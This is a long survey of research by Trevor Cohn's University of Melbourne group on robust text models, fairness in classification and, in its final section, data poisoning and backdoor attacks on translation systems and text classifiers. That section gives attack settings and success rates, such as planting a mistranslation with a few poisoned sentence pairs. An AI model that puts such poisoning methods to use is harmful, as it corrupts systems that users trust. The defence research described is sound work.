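# Trevor Cohn's students and collaborators at the University of Melbourne: research on robust, fair and poison-resistant language models

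## The people and the first work on robust text models, 2015 to 2020

Trevor Cohn is a professor in the School of Computing and Information Systems at the University of Melbourne. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse, translate or produce human language. From about 2015, he and several colleagues supervised a few students and research fellows who studied how language models fail. A model that sorts product reviews well in the laboratory may make mistakes when a customer misspells a word. It may also work better for some groups of people than for others, or learn harmful behaviour from training examples that an attacker has planted. The Melbourne researchers studied these problems in roughly that order, and Yitong Li, a doctoral student, did most of the early work.

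They were an informal circle inside the university's NLP group, and their ties to Cohn differed a good deal.

| Person | Position at Melbourne | Supervisors | Years at Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yitong Li | Doctoral student | Timothy Baldwin, Trevor Cohn | 2015–2020 |
| Shivashankar Subramanian | Doctoral student | Baldwin, Cohn | 2017–2020 |
| Xudong Han | Master's student, then doctoral student | Cohn, Baldwin (doctorate) | 2018–2019; 2020–2023 |
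| Jun Wang | Master's student, then doctoral student | Cohn, Benjamin Rubinstein, Chang Xu (doctorate) | 2018–2019; doctorate from 2020 |
| Aili Shen | Doctoral student, then research fellow | Baldwin, Jianzhong Qi, Bahar Salehi (doctorate) | 2016–2020; 2020–2022 |
| Xuanli He | Master's student; later a collaborator from outside | None for this work | Master's degree 2015 |

### Students, fellows and supervisors

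Four of the six were Cohn's doctoral students. Li arrived in 2015 from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Baldwin, who supervised both Li and Subramanian with Cohn, dates Subramanian's doctorate to 2017–2020. Subramanian, who also publishes as S. Shivashankar, lists in *About Myself* five years in data analytics at Ericsson Research India, ending in August 2016. His doctoral papers dealt with political text such as party manifestos and campaign pledges, and his fairness papers came later. Han and Wang each took a Melbourne master's degree in 2018 and 2019 and began a doctorate in 2020.

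Shen's doctoral thesis, *A multi-faceted approach to document quality assessment* (2020), is about how a program can judge the grammar, readability and correctness of documents such as Wikipedia articles. Her doctorate did not involve Cohn or fairness. She stayed at Melbourne as a research fellow from July 2020 to June 2022, according to The Org's directory entry *Aili Shen*, and joined the fairness work during those years.

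Xuanli He had the loosest tie to Cohn's group. After his Melbourne master's, he worked at IBM Research Australia and then at Monash University, also in Melbourne, where he completed his doctorate in 2022. He co-authored a machine translation paper with Cohn in 2017. Their work on poisoned training data began to appear in 2022, the year he moved to University College London.

The supervisors had different specialties. AIMedTech, an Australian centre for medical computing, describes Cohn's field as probabilistic and statistical machine learning for language, with applications including machine translation. Baldwin had degrees in linguistics and computer science and long experience with untidy text from the web. He and Marco Lui had built langid.py, a widely used program that identifies a document's language, which Li later used both as a tool and as a baseline to improve on. Rubinstein specialised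 in the security and privacy of machine learning, so he was well suited to supervise Wang's research on attacks. Lea Frermann, a lecturer at Melbourne by 2020, joined Baldwin and Cohn for the fairness project. Underline's *Lea Frermann* lists psychology, computational modelling, fairness and evaluation among her subjects.

### Basic terms

A neural language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it makes a prediction. In Li's first experiments, the model turned each film review into 384 numbers, and a final layer used them to compute the probabilities that the review was positive or negative.

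Those numbers can contain information that the task doesn't need, including protected attributes. A protected attribute is a trait of a text's author or subject, such as gender or race, that should not lead a model to treat people worse. To test whether a representation contains such a trait, researchers train a second model, called a discriminator, to recover it. For example, a discriminator might guess whether a man or a woman wrote a product review, given only the numbers that represent the review. In debiasing, adversarial training means training the main model so that the discriminator cannot recover the attribute.

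The later research on attacks also uses the terms "data poisoning" and "backdoor". Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns. For example, someone might publish deliberately wrong translations on web pages that a company is likely to collect. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A review classifier with a backdoor might mark every review containing a certain nonsense word as favourable but otherwise work normally.

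### Making models less sensitive

Li first studied small disturbances in text, such as typing errors, abbreviations and slang, which often lead neural networks to give confident wrong answers. In *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016) adapted a method from image research that penalises a model during training for being too sensitive to such disturbances.

The reasoning runs as follows. Let M be the model, x its input and p a small disturbance. The output then moves by M(x + p) − M(x), and for a very small p this is close to the derivative of the output with respect to the input, multiplied by p. If training keeps that derivative small, a small disturbance can move the output only a little. Words are awkward here, because they are discrete: there is no text that lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great". Li and colleagues therefore applied the idea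 one step further in, to the representation h, where every value can shift smoothly. They also used the derivative of the training loss L, the measure of how wrong the prediction is, in place of the derivative of the output:

$$\mathcal{L} = L + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}} \right\|_2$$

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is itself a derivative, and training works by taking derivatives, so the method needs second derivatives. This slowed training modestly, with one dataset taking 35 to 40 minutes instead of about 30.

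Li and colleagues tried the penalty on four collections of short texts: film reviews, customer reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and sentences labelled as subjective or objective. The model was a convolutional network, which scans a sentence in windows of three to five words. To imitate unknown words, they replaced each word in the test sentences with a blank symbol at a probability of 0, 10, 20 or 30%. On customer reviews, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 83.2% on clean text to 77.9% at the highest noise level, compared with 79.3% at that level for the penalised model with λ at 0.01.

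Li and colleagues reported the best result in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset and noise, but they chose the best weight separately for each combination. With the weight λ fixed at 0.01, the gain at the highest noise level was between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. A weight of 1 lowered accuracy on film reviews, both clean and noisy.

They also trained the model on film reviews and tested it on product reviews. The penalty raised accuracy from 67.5% to 72.0%. Dropout, a technique most researchers already used, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reached 71.6%. When they trained the model on product reviews and tested it on film reviews, accuracy was 61.0% for the ordinary model, 62.2% with dropout and 62.5% with the penalty. The penalty improved on the ordinary model in both tests, but was only slightly better than dropout.

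Replacing words with a blank symbol also bears little resemblance to how people change sentences, and Li and colleagues planned to try more realistic noise next. Li did so with Cohn and Baldwin in the 2017 paper *Robust Training under Linguistic Adversity*, changing the training sentences instead of the loss. They replaced words with others of similar meaning and rearranged the grammar but kept the label, so that the classifier was trained on several wordings of the same opinion. The gradient penalty protects against any small change in the representation, whatever its cause, while training on altered sentences protects against the changes the researchers thought to make, which can be large.

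In the same year, Li entered Build It Break It, a contest in which some teams built language systems and others wrote examples to make them fail. He placed first as a builder with convolutional networks and third as a breaker with a program trained by reinforcement learning to alter sentences.

### New kinds of text

NLP researchers say the domain changes when the source or style of the text changes, for example when a model trained on news reports is applied to tweets. Misspelling or rewording a film review does not put it in a new domain. The two simple ways to train on several domains are both wasteful. Separate models cannot learn from one another's examples, and a single model trained on the pooled text loses information specific to one domain.

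In *What's in a Domain?*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) gave each text a shared and a private representation, and the classifier used both. Adversarial training made it as hard as possible for a discriminator to predict the domain from the shared representation, which left domain-specific information to the private one.

They built this in two ways. The "conditional" version had a separate private network for each training domain. For text from a new domain, Li and colleagues ran it through each private network in turn and kept the most confident answer. This scored only 0.8 percentage points lower than always knowing the best choice. The "generative" version had one private network for all domains. Its training loss fell when the private representation revealed the domain and rose when the shared one did.

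The main test was language identification. Li and colleagues trained on documents in 97 languages from five sources, including Wikipedia and a collection of European Union law, and tested on seven other collections. A plain network averaged 92.7% accuracy on the unfamiliar text, and adding a domain discriminator raised this only to 92.8%. The conditional model reached 93.7% without a discriminator and 94.9% with one, compared with 93.6% for langid.py and 91.0% for Google's CLD2. The discriminator forces out some information, and it became useful once the model could keep that information elsewhere.

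The gains were largest on two collections of short documents, where scores rose from the plain network's 85.2% to 92.6% and from its 92.2% to 97.9%. On a set of medical documents, the best model did worse than the plain network, 91.3% against 93.1%. Li and colleagues attributed this to medical text being unlike any of the training domains and to the names of drugs and diseases, which many languages borrow unchanged. On text from the five training domains, langid.py still did slightly better, 97.1% against 96.9%. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained on reviews of 16 kinds of product and tested on four others. The generative version beat the plain network on all four, by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

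The earlier models required a domain label for every training text. In 2019 Li, Baldwin and Cohn published a model for collections in which only some texts have one. It inferred the missing labels and switched parts of its network on or off accordingly.

### Hiding the author

Text differs between groups of writers, much as it does between domains. A model trained mainly on text by middle-aged men may do worse on text by young women, and it may use signs of an author's age or sex as a shortcut. Privacy is also a problem when a phone sends a remote server a representation of a message instead of the message itself, because whoever receives the representation may be able to work out who wrote the message. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) addressed both problems with one method in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*. They thanked Rubinstein for his comments on the work, two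 years before he began to supervise Wang.

The method keeps the discriminator from the domain work and drops the private representation, so that the trait has nowhere to go. For a text x with correct answer y and protected attribute b, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_M} \max_{\theta_D} \; \mathcal{X}(\hat{y}, y) - \lambda \, \mathcal{X}(\hat{b}, b)$$

Here 𝒳 is the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The task prediction is ŷ and the attribute prediction is b̂, while θ_M and θ_D are the parameters of the main model and the discriminator. Because the discriminator's loss is subtracted, maximising over θ_D makes the discriminator as accurate as possible, while minimising over θ_M makes the task prediction accurate and the discriminator inaccurate.

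In practice both happen in a single pass. The discriminator computes its error in predicting the attribute and corrects its own parameters as usual. The program then reverses the sign of the correction before passing it back to the representation, so that the change there hinders the discriminator instead of helping it. With several attributes, each has its own discriminator and its own weighted term, and Li and colleagues set every weight λ to 0.001.

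Their first task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. They used 600 English sentences from the review site Trustpilot, each labelled with the author's sex and age group (under 35 or over 45). Because this was so little text, they first trained the tagger on a larger collection of English web text. Without adversarial training, the tagger correctly labelled 91.4% of words by older authors and 89.9% by younger ones, a gap of 1.5 points. With adversarial training, it correctly labelled 92.3% and 92.0%, a gap of 0.3 points. The gap between women and men fell from 0.2 to 0.1 points, which means little with so few sentences.

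Accuracy rose for every group, a surprising result for a method that removes information. Li and colleagues guessed that the discriminators reduced overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. Results on African-American Vernacular English, which was absent from both taggers' training data, fit that guess. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 80.5% on song lyrics, from 81.4% to 85.8% on subtitles and from 59.9% to 65.4% on tweets. Those texts did not record the author's age or sex, so the improvement is evidence of robustness but does not show whether gaps between such groups changed.

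The second task was to predict the star ratings, from one to five, that Trustpilot customers gave. Li and colleagues took 10,000 English-language reviews from each of five countries and protected the reviewers' age, sex and location. They scored the predicted ratings by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. To measure privacy, they used each discriminator as an attacker on unseen reviews. An attacker could always guess the most common group without learning anything from the representation, so the score from that guess is the baseline.

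| Training | Rating F1 (%) | Attacker's accuracy: age (%) | Sex (%) | Location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest group | – | 57.8 | 62.3 | 20.0 |
| Ordinary model | 40.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 53.4 |
| Adversarial, location only | 40.2 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, all three attributes | 40.2 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 28.1 |

The rating score did not drop. Sex became almost impossible to recover. The attacker could recover location from the ordinary model in more than half of all cases, but protection brought this much closer to the rate of blind guessing. Protection worked less well for age, where the attacker kept about half of its advantage over blind guessing. Location leaked more when all three attributes were protected at once than when it was protected alone.

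How much privacy this provides depends on the attacker. In the experiment, the attacker was the same discriminator that the model had learned to defeat. A new classifier trained on the finished representations would have been a harder test. Li and colleagues acknowledged a related limit: their method did not reduce accuracy, but it gave no provable bound on what an observer could learn. Differential privacy, the main alternative, provides such a bound by adding measured noise, which usually reduces accuracy. In 2020 Li worked on providing this guarantee with Lingjuan Lyu and Xuanli He, in two papers on differentially private text representations.

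Other researchers used the 2018 method as a standard example. *How to keep text private?* (2022), a review of privacy methods in NLP, uses it to explain adversarial representation learning, and *You Are What You Write* (2022) cites it for handling several protected attributes at once.

### From the thesis to fairness

Li's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Representation of Natural Language Processing* (2019), describes three problems in the order he encountered them: people express the same meaning in different words and constructions; collections of text mix domains, and systems fail on domains they were not trained on; and many applications are biased towards the demographic groups that wrote their training text. The university's record dates the thesis to 2019, but Li and Baldwin both give 2020 as the end of the doctorate. Li may have submitted the thesis in 2019 and completed the degree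 in 2020.

The third problem became a separate project. In March 2020, Cohn advertised for people to measure bias across NLP applications and find ways to reduce it, with adversarial machine learning among the methods (Cohn 2020, *1 Postdoc and 2 PhD positions at Melbourne University*). Baldwin, Cohn and Frermann, who held an Australian Research Council grant for fairness in NLP, were to supervise. Han had started his doctorate in February.

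Li's experiments left open whether hiding an author's traits from a discriminator is enough to make a model equally accurate for everyone. He and his supervisors had not measured both things on the same task. They measured the gaps between groups on the tagging task, and how much a discriminator could still recover about the author's traits on the rating task.

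## Fairness in text classification, 2020 to 2023

The Australian Research Council awarded the University of Melbourne AUD 470,000 for Baldwin, Cohn and Frermann's fairness project, under grant number DP200102519. The project ran from February 2020 to June 2023. According to the council's public grant record, *Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the researchers were to measure how unevenly NLP models perform across demographic groups, then build fairer models whose representations expose less private information. Li's 2018 method was meant to improve both fairness and privacy, but Han's first experiments showed that a model can improve on one and hardly at all on the other.

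### Equal opportunity and the two main datasets

Most of the group's papers judge fairness by equal opportunity. A model meets this criterion if, for each correct label, it is right equally often for every group. With Y as the correct label, ŷ as the prediction and A as a protected attribute with two values, the condition is

$$P(\hat{y}=y \mid Y=y, A=0) = P(\hat{y}=y \mid Y=y, A=1)$$

Each side of the equation is the model's recall for one group, which is the share of that group's cases with label y that the model labels correctly. The criterion originally covered only the label that brings an advantage, such as approval for a loan, but the Melbourne researchers usually applied it to every label.

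Suppose a program screens job applications from 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men, and accepts 90 of the women and 70 of the men. Its recall is 90% for women and 70% for men, a gap of 20 percentage points. If it also correctly rejects 80% of the unqualified applicants in each group, the gap for that label is zero. The researchers usually combined such gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which here gives √((20² + 0²)/2), or about 14 points. Squaring gives a large gap on one label more weight than small gaps on several.

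Moji, one of two datasets that appear in almost all of this work, contains tweets for which a model must predict whether the author used a happy or a sad emoji. Each tweet also has a "race" label, which is inferred from whether its language resembles African American or Standard American English, not stated by the author. Researchers deliberately skewed the training tweets so that 80% of the happy ones are in African American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English. A model can therefore learn to use dialect as a shortcut for mood. The test tweets are balanced, so the shortcut fails there, and removing it can raise accuracy.

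Bios contains online biographies, with about 257,000 for training, and the task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has. The protected attribute is gender. The professions are naturally imbalanced by gender (91% of the nurses are women, against 15% of the surgeons), and the test set has the same imbalance, so debiasing on Bios tends to reduce accuracy.

### Several discriminators

Adversarial training against one discriminator often leaves enough information for a new classifier to recover the protected attribute. Adding more discriminators helps little if they all learn to use the same clues. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a penalty that pushes the discriminators apart:

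$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \neq j} \left\| h_{A_i}^{\top} h_{A_j} \right\|_F^2$$

Here h_{A_i} is the internal representation of discriminator i, and λ_diff sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the representations of any two discriminators are orthogonal, meaning that they have no direction in common. Each discriminator then has to predict the attribute in a different way, and the main model has to prevent all of them from predicting it.

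On Moji, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 71.6%, with recall gaps of 31.8 points on one sentiment label and 48.4 on the other. With three differing discriminators, accuracy rose to 74.5% and the gaps fell to 8.4 and 24.7 points. With a single discriminator, accuracy was 74.3% and the gaps were 13.0 and 28.6 points.

Han and colleagues also ran the harder privacy test missing from Li's work, training a new classifier to recover the dialect from the finished representation. It was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% from the ordinary model's representation and 50% by guessing. The dialect was therefore almost as easy to recover as before, even though the predictions had become much more equal.

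Iterative null-space projection (INLP), a 2020 method by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, had the opposite effect. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes from the representation the direction the classifier used, and repeats. On Moji, INLP cut the new classifier's success to 66.6%, but left the first recall gap at 25.1 points and lowered accuracy to 68.5%. Shen, Han and their supervisors studied this mismatch across several methods in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022) and found that hiding an attribute does not ensure equal performance.

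### Fewer labels, and a better-informed discriminator

Adversarial training normally requires a protected-attribute label for every training text. In *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) reduced this requirement to a small number of labelled texts. They trained the discriminator separately from the main model, so the main model could still learn from all the texts.

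They used this in a later study, where only 28% of the Bios texts had labels for both gender and the wealth of the person's country. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) pointed out that an ordinary discriminator promotes demographic parity, under which each group must receive favourable predictions at the same rate. An employer could meet that criterion by choosing carefully among one group's applicants and at random among the other's, as long as it hired the same share of each. Equal opportunity instead compares people who have the same correct label, so they gave the discriminator that label as an extra input.

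To compare methods, the researchers picked the fairest model that lost no more than 5% in accuracy. On Moji, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 72.3% and a gap of 38.8 points. Training with one ordinary discriminator gave 68.1% and 7.1 points, and training with one that also received the correct label gave 70.3% and 4.8 points. On Bios, with four groups defined by gender and wealth, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 81.5% and a gap of 44.5 points. The ordinary discriminator gave 77.2% and 38.0 points, and the new one gave 77.6% and 36.3 points. The difference between the two discriminators on Bios was smaller than the variation between training runs.

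### Balanced training and the gated model

A much simpler approach is to correct the training data. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, which appeared at a conference in 2022, gave each group equal influence within each label. If n_y is the number of training texts with label y, n_{y,g} the number of those from group g, and |G| the number of groups, each text receives the weight

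$$w_{y,g} = \frac{n_y}{|G| \; n_{y,g}}$$

The Bios training data contains biographies of 11,189 female and 1,127 male nurses. Weighting would count each man's biography about 5.5 times and each woman's 0.55 times, while keeping the total weight of nurses relative to other professions the same. Discarding texts from the larger group can achieve the same balance. On Bios this worked better than weighting, even though it cut the training set from 257,000 texts to 37,000. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4% and the gap from 16.0 to 9.7 points. Training with three differing discriminators reduced accuracy less, to 81.1%, but left a gap of 12.6 points.

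On Moji, balanced training raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0% and left a combined gap of 21.5 points, compared with 18.5 for the method with several discriminators. Han and colleagues give the ordinary model's gap as 31.0 points. However, the two gaps in Han's earlier paper combine to 41 for a model with the same accuracy, so the improvement was probably larger than it appears. Balanced training took about half a minute on Moji, less than ordinary training, while the method with several discriminators took about an hour.

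The gated model in the same paper uses the protected attribute instead of hiding it. Every text passes through a shared network and through another network reserved for the author's group, much as in Li's 2018 model for several domains. When the model was trained on skewed data, its accuracy on Moji fell to 64.8% and the gap grew to 65.2 points, because it could now use the group given in its input to predict the label. With balanced training, it reached 74.9% accuracy with a gap of 13.8 points on Moji, and 79.4% with a gap of 9.2 points on Bios.

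Han and colleagues also corrected a gated model after training by mixing the outputs of the group networks. They chose the mixture using separate development data. It reduced the Moji gap to 7.1 points at 73.5% accuracy, but for one of the two groups it relied almost entirely on the other group's network. The method also requires each author's group label at prediction time, unless the mixture is even.

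### Penalising unequal losses

Balanced training fixes its weights by counting texts before training begins. A group can still do badly after that, for example because its texts are harder to classify. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, instead penalised differences in the model's loss as they arose:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda \sum_{y} \sum_{a} \left| \mathcal{L}_{ce}^{y,a} - \mathcal{L}_{ce}^{y} \right|$$

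The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss over all texts. The expression inside the bars compares the loss for texts with label y from group a with the loss for all texts with label y. With two groups, the penalty in effect adds λ to the weight of the group with the higher loss and subtracts λ from the weight of the other. Their second objective instead compares each group's loss with the overall loss, which also pushes the model to do equally well on different labels.

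The penalty works because the cross-entropy loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Averaged over a group, this roughly tracks the negative logarithm of recall, so groups with equal losses should have similar recall. The match is approximate because a change in the model's confidence can alter the loss without altering recall, which depends only on whether the predicted labels are correct.

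On Moji, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 72.1% and a gap of 40.2 points. The penalty within each label raised accuracy to 75.0% and cut the gap to 10.8 points, while the overall version reached 75.2% and 11.5 points. These were the smallest gaps among the methods tested, although weighting the data gave a higher accuracy of 76.2%, with a gap of 14.7 points. On Bios, the two penalties cut the gap from 16.7 points to 12.8 and 12.7, and lowered accuracy by less than one point. FairBatch, a method from other researchers that adjusts during training how often it samples each group, did better than both penalties on Bios, with a gap of 10.8 points and slightly higher accuracy.

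All these methods need at least some demographic labels, which organisations often lack or may not collect. In *Everybody Needs Good Neighbours*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) proposed a method that does without them. It finds neighbourhoods of similar examples that the model handles well or badly, and treats these as the groups. An existing debiasing method then reduces the difference between them. This can help a demographic group only to the extent that the badly handled neighbourhoods overlap with it.

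### Combined attributes and skewed data

A model can be fair on each attribute separately and still perform worse for people with certain combinations of attributes. Suppose four groups are of equal size, and recall is 90% for white women and men of colour but 70% for white men and women of colour. Recall is then 80% for women, men, white people and people of colour, so checking one attribute at a time would not reveal the gap.

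In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) tested debiasing methods on hate speech detection, using tweets labelled with the author's gender, age, location and race. These four attributes produce 80 groups, counting each trait alone and every combination of traits. For each group, they measured how far recall was from overall recall. They compared INLP with a constrained model, which limits this deviation during training, and allowed each method to lose up to 5% in performance.

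| Hate speech model | F1 | Average deviation (points) | Worst deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.806 | 10.2 | 33.8 |
| INLP, all 80 groups | 0.778 | 8.6 | 45.3 |
| Constrained, single attributes | 0.777 | 4.8 | 23.0 |
| Constrained, all 80 groups | 0.759 | 5.9 | 13.5 |

INLP improved the average, but the worst-off group fared worse than under the ordinary model. Constraints on all 80 groups gave the worst-off group the best result, but somewhat worsened the average and F1. The second task was to tell nurses from surgeons by their biographies, with gender and wealth as the attributes. On this task, constraints on single attributes reduced the worst deviation more, from 35.0 to 13.4 points, while constraints on all groups reduced it to 17.0.

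In *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem, rare labels, and methods that emphasize these labels in training. In one test, 90% of the tweets were happy and each mood was associated with one dialect. A leading method for rare labels raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.79 but widened the gap between groups from 30 to 38 points. Adding a penalty for treating the groups differently cut the gap to 15 points but lowered F1 to 0.72.

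Most studies had tested their methods on Moji and Bios with one fixed degree of skew. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, varied it, using a single number α to mix the original distribution with a balanced one. For example, with α at 0, 1 and 2, women made up 90%, 50% and 10% of the nurses in the training data. They tested eight debiasing methods and found no single best one:

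- On tweets where one mood was much more common than the other, weighting the data and Shen's overall loss penalty did best.
- On Bios, when only the gender balance within professions changed, the methods with discriminators gave the fairest results.
- On a third task, scoring the mood of Facebook posts from 1 to 9, INLP came first. It raised the correlation with human scores from 0.63 to 0.70 and also narrowed the difference between men and women.

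INLP had been among the weakest methods on tweets, but Han and colleagues suggested that its simple linear form suited the small Facebook dataset, where deeper methods overfitted. Discarding texts to balance the data failed completely on the Facebook dataset because some groups had hardly any texts.

### FairLib and the choice between models

Differences in tuning had also distorted earlier comparisons. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) released *fairlib*, an open-source library of 14 debiasing methods that share data handling, training code and fairness measures. The library saves the settings of every run so that other researchers can repeat it, and it selects models by the same rule for every method. Users can also combine methods, such as balanced training with a discriminator.

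The table gives some results after tuning in FairLib. In 2021, Shen adapted contrastive learning for fairness by pulling together the representations of texts with the same label and pushing apart those of texts from the same group.

| Method | Moji accuracy (%) | Moji gap (points) | Bios accuracy (%) | Bios gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 72.3 | 38.8 | 82.3 | 14.9 |
| Balanced training | 75.4 | 12.3 | 83.8 | 9.5 |
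| One discriminator | 75.6 | 10.7 | 81.7 | 9.3 |
| Several differing discriminators | 75.6 | 9.6 | 81.9 | 9.4 |
| Loss penalty within each label | 75.3 | 10.8 | 81.8 | 11.1 |
| Contrastive learning | 75.7 | 12.2 | 82.1 | 15.7 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 14.4 | 82.3 | 11.4 |

After retuning, four methods did better than in their original papers, including INLP and the single discriminator that Li used in 2018. Before retuning, using several discriminators had beaten using one by 3.7 points on Moji. Retuning cut that lead to 1.1 points, and on Bios there was no lead. Part of the apparent progress between methods came from how carefully researchers had tuned them.

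Even with equal tuning, someone has to choose between a more accurate model and a fairer one. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) discusses comparing models by their distance from an ideal model with perfect accuracy and no fairness gap, a measure Han had introduced with balanced training. On Bios, balanced training is 16.17 points short of perfect accuracy and has a gap of 9.46 points, so its distance is √(16.17² + 9.46²), or 18.7. One discriminator has a slightly smaller gap but is less accurate, so its distance is √(18.34² + 9.26²), or 20.5. Balanced training is better by this measure, but the measure gives a point of accuracy and a point of fairness equal weight, and a hospital or a court might weight them differently.

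The distance describes one model, but most debiasing methods have a setting that produces a range of models, from more accurate to fairer. Han and colleagues compared four methods on Bios under seven common rules for picking one model from that range, such as "most accurate" or "fairest within a 5-point loss of accuracy". Each method came first under at least one rule, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the rule.

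They instead plot the best fairness a method can reach at each level of accuracy and measure the area under that curve. The method with several differing discriminators scored highest, at 44.5, followed by the single discriminator that also received the correct label, at 44.0. INLP scored lowest, at 39.8. Users who require a minimum accuracy or fairness can measure the area under only the part of the curve that meets it.

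They also asked researchers to report exactly how they calculate a gap. In the invented example of 90% and 70% recall, the groups are 20 points apart, each is 10 points from the average, and the worse-off group reaches 87.5% of the average. Researchers use all three figures to measure fairness.

These experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of labels, though Han and colleagues expected their evaluation framework to extend to text generation. The framework applies directly when a generative model chooses between set answers, such as accepting or rejecting an application, because researchers can still count the correct answers for each group. For free-form replies, they would first have to decide what counts as correct. The debiasing methods are harder to transfer because most require the model's training data or internal representations, which companies that sell access to a model often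 don't share.

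## Data poisoning and backdoors, 2020 to 2025

In 2020, as the fairness project was starting, Wang, Chang Xu, Rubinstein and Cohn began to study whether an outsider could plant a behaviour in a translation system by tampering with its training text. Facebook funded the first papers, which its researcher Francisco Guzmán co-wrote. These papers showed that such attacks work, and from 2021 the group turned increasingly to defences. It judged both attacks and defences by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

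### Attacks on translation systems

Neural machine translation systems learn from sentences paired with their translations, many of which developers collect from the web. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who cannot see the system or edit its training data, but can publish web pages in two languages. In one test, the attacker wanted a German-English system to translate "help refugees" as "stop refugees" and everything else correctly.

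With a training set of about 200,000 sentence pairs, 32 poisoned pairs were enough for the attack to succeed at least 65% of the time. Xu and colleagues also retrained the winning system from a 2019 translation competition on 29.6 million pairs. The attack succeeded 53% of the time with 2,048 poisoned pairs (less than 0.01%) and 87% with 4,096. General translation quality hardly changed, so ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the attack.

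Further training on clean text almost removed the behaviour, with the attack's average success rate never above 3%. Starting from a clean system gave little protection if the later training text was poisoned. Xu and colleagues therefore advised developers to check the later text most carefully and to add verified translations of names and phrases that an attacker might target.

Developers also make extra sentence pairs by machine-translating text in one language. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, assumed an attacker who can add sentences only to that single-language text. About 1,000 sentences among 5 million, or 0.02%, were enough for the attack to succeed. Giving the trusted pairs more weight in training partly defended against the attack, but it lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, by more than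 two points.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024), Wang, Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add text only to a language pair with little training data, such as Malay and Javanese. Poisoning less than 0.01% of the data gave an average attack success rate of about 20% in pairs with plenty of data, such as Indonesian and English, whose text the attacker had not changed. Such attacks are hard to prevent because few people or programs can check text in languages with little training data.

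### Limiting the influence of each example

The group's first defence was for text classifiers. A poisoned example usually contradicts what the model has learned so far, so it causes an unusually large correction during training. In 2020, *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* proposed limiting these corrections instead of searching for the poisoned examples. Xu, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to NLP in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (2021). The defender must control training, but doesn't need to know what the attack looks like or whether there is one.

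For each training text x, the program calculates the gradient g(x), which is the correction that the text calls for. If the gradient is longer than a limit c, the program shortens it to c. It then adds up the gradients in a batch b, adds random noise and takes the average:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{|b|}\left(\sum_{x \in b} \frac{g(x)}{\max(1, \|g(x)\|/c)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 c^2 I)\right)$$

The setting σ controls the amount of noise. Together, the two steps provide differential privacy, the guarantee that Li had also worked on. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models, the training procedure A satisfies

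$$\Pr(A(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

With a small ε and δ, no single example can change the result much, but the guarantee weakens quickly for groups of examples because the factor for k examples is e^{kε}. If ε is 0.1, one example can change a probability by a factor of about 1.1, but 100 examples can change it by a factor of about 22,000. Ma et al., in *Data Poisoning Against Differentially-Private Learners*, likewise found that private training resists a few poisoned examples but protects less as the attacker adds more.

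Xu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of model, using film reviews, questions and Wikipedia entries, and poisoned less than 0.5% of the training texts. They calculated attack success after subtracting the errors that a model makes without the trigger. In six of nine tests where the attacker had no access to the model, suitable settings brought attack success below 5% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. In one of the best cases, which used a convolutional network on Wikipedia entries, attack success fell from 94.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.5%. The method also weakened attacks that used knowledge of the model, though the group tested these attacks only on the two simpler models.

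The third model, BERT, is a pre-trained language model from Google that researchers adapt to particular tasks. It was harder to protect, as these results for selected settings show:

| BERT's task | Attack success, shortening only (%) | Noise only (%) | Both (%) | Accuracy with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.1 | 90.8 | 33.9 | 86.8 |
| Wikipedia entries | 99.4 | 99.2 | 44.5 | 99.2 |
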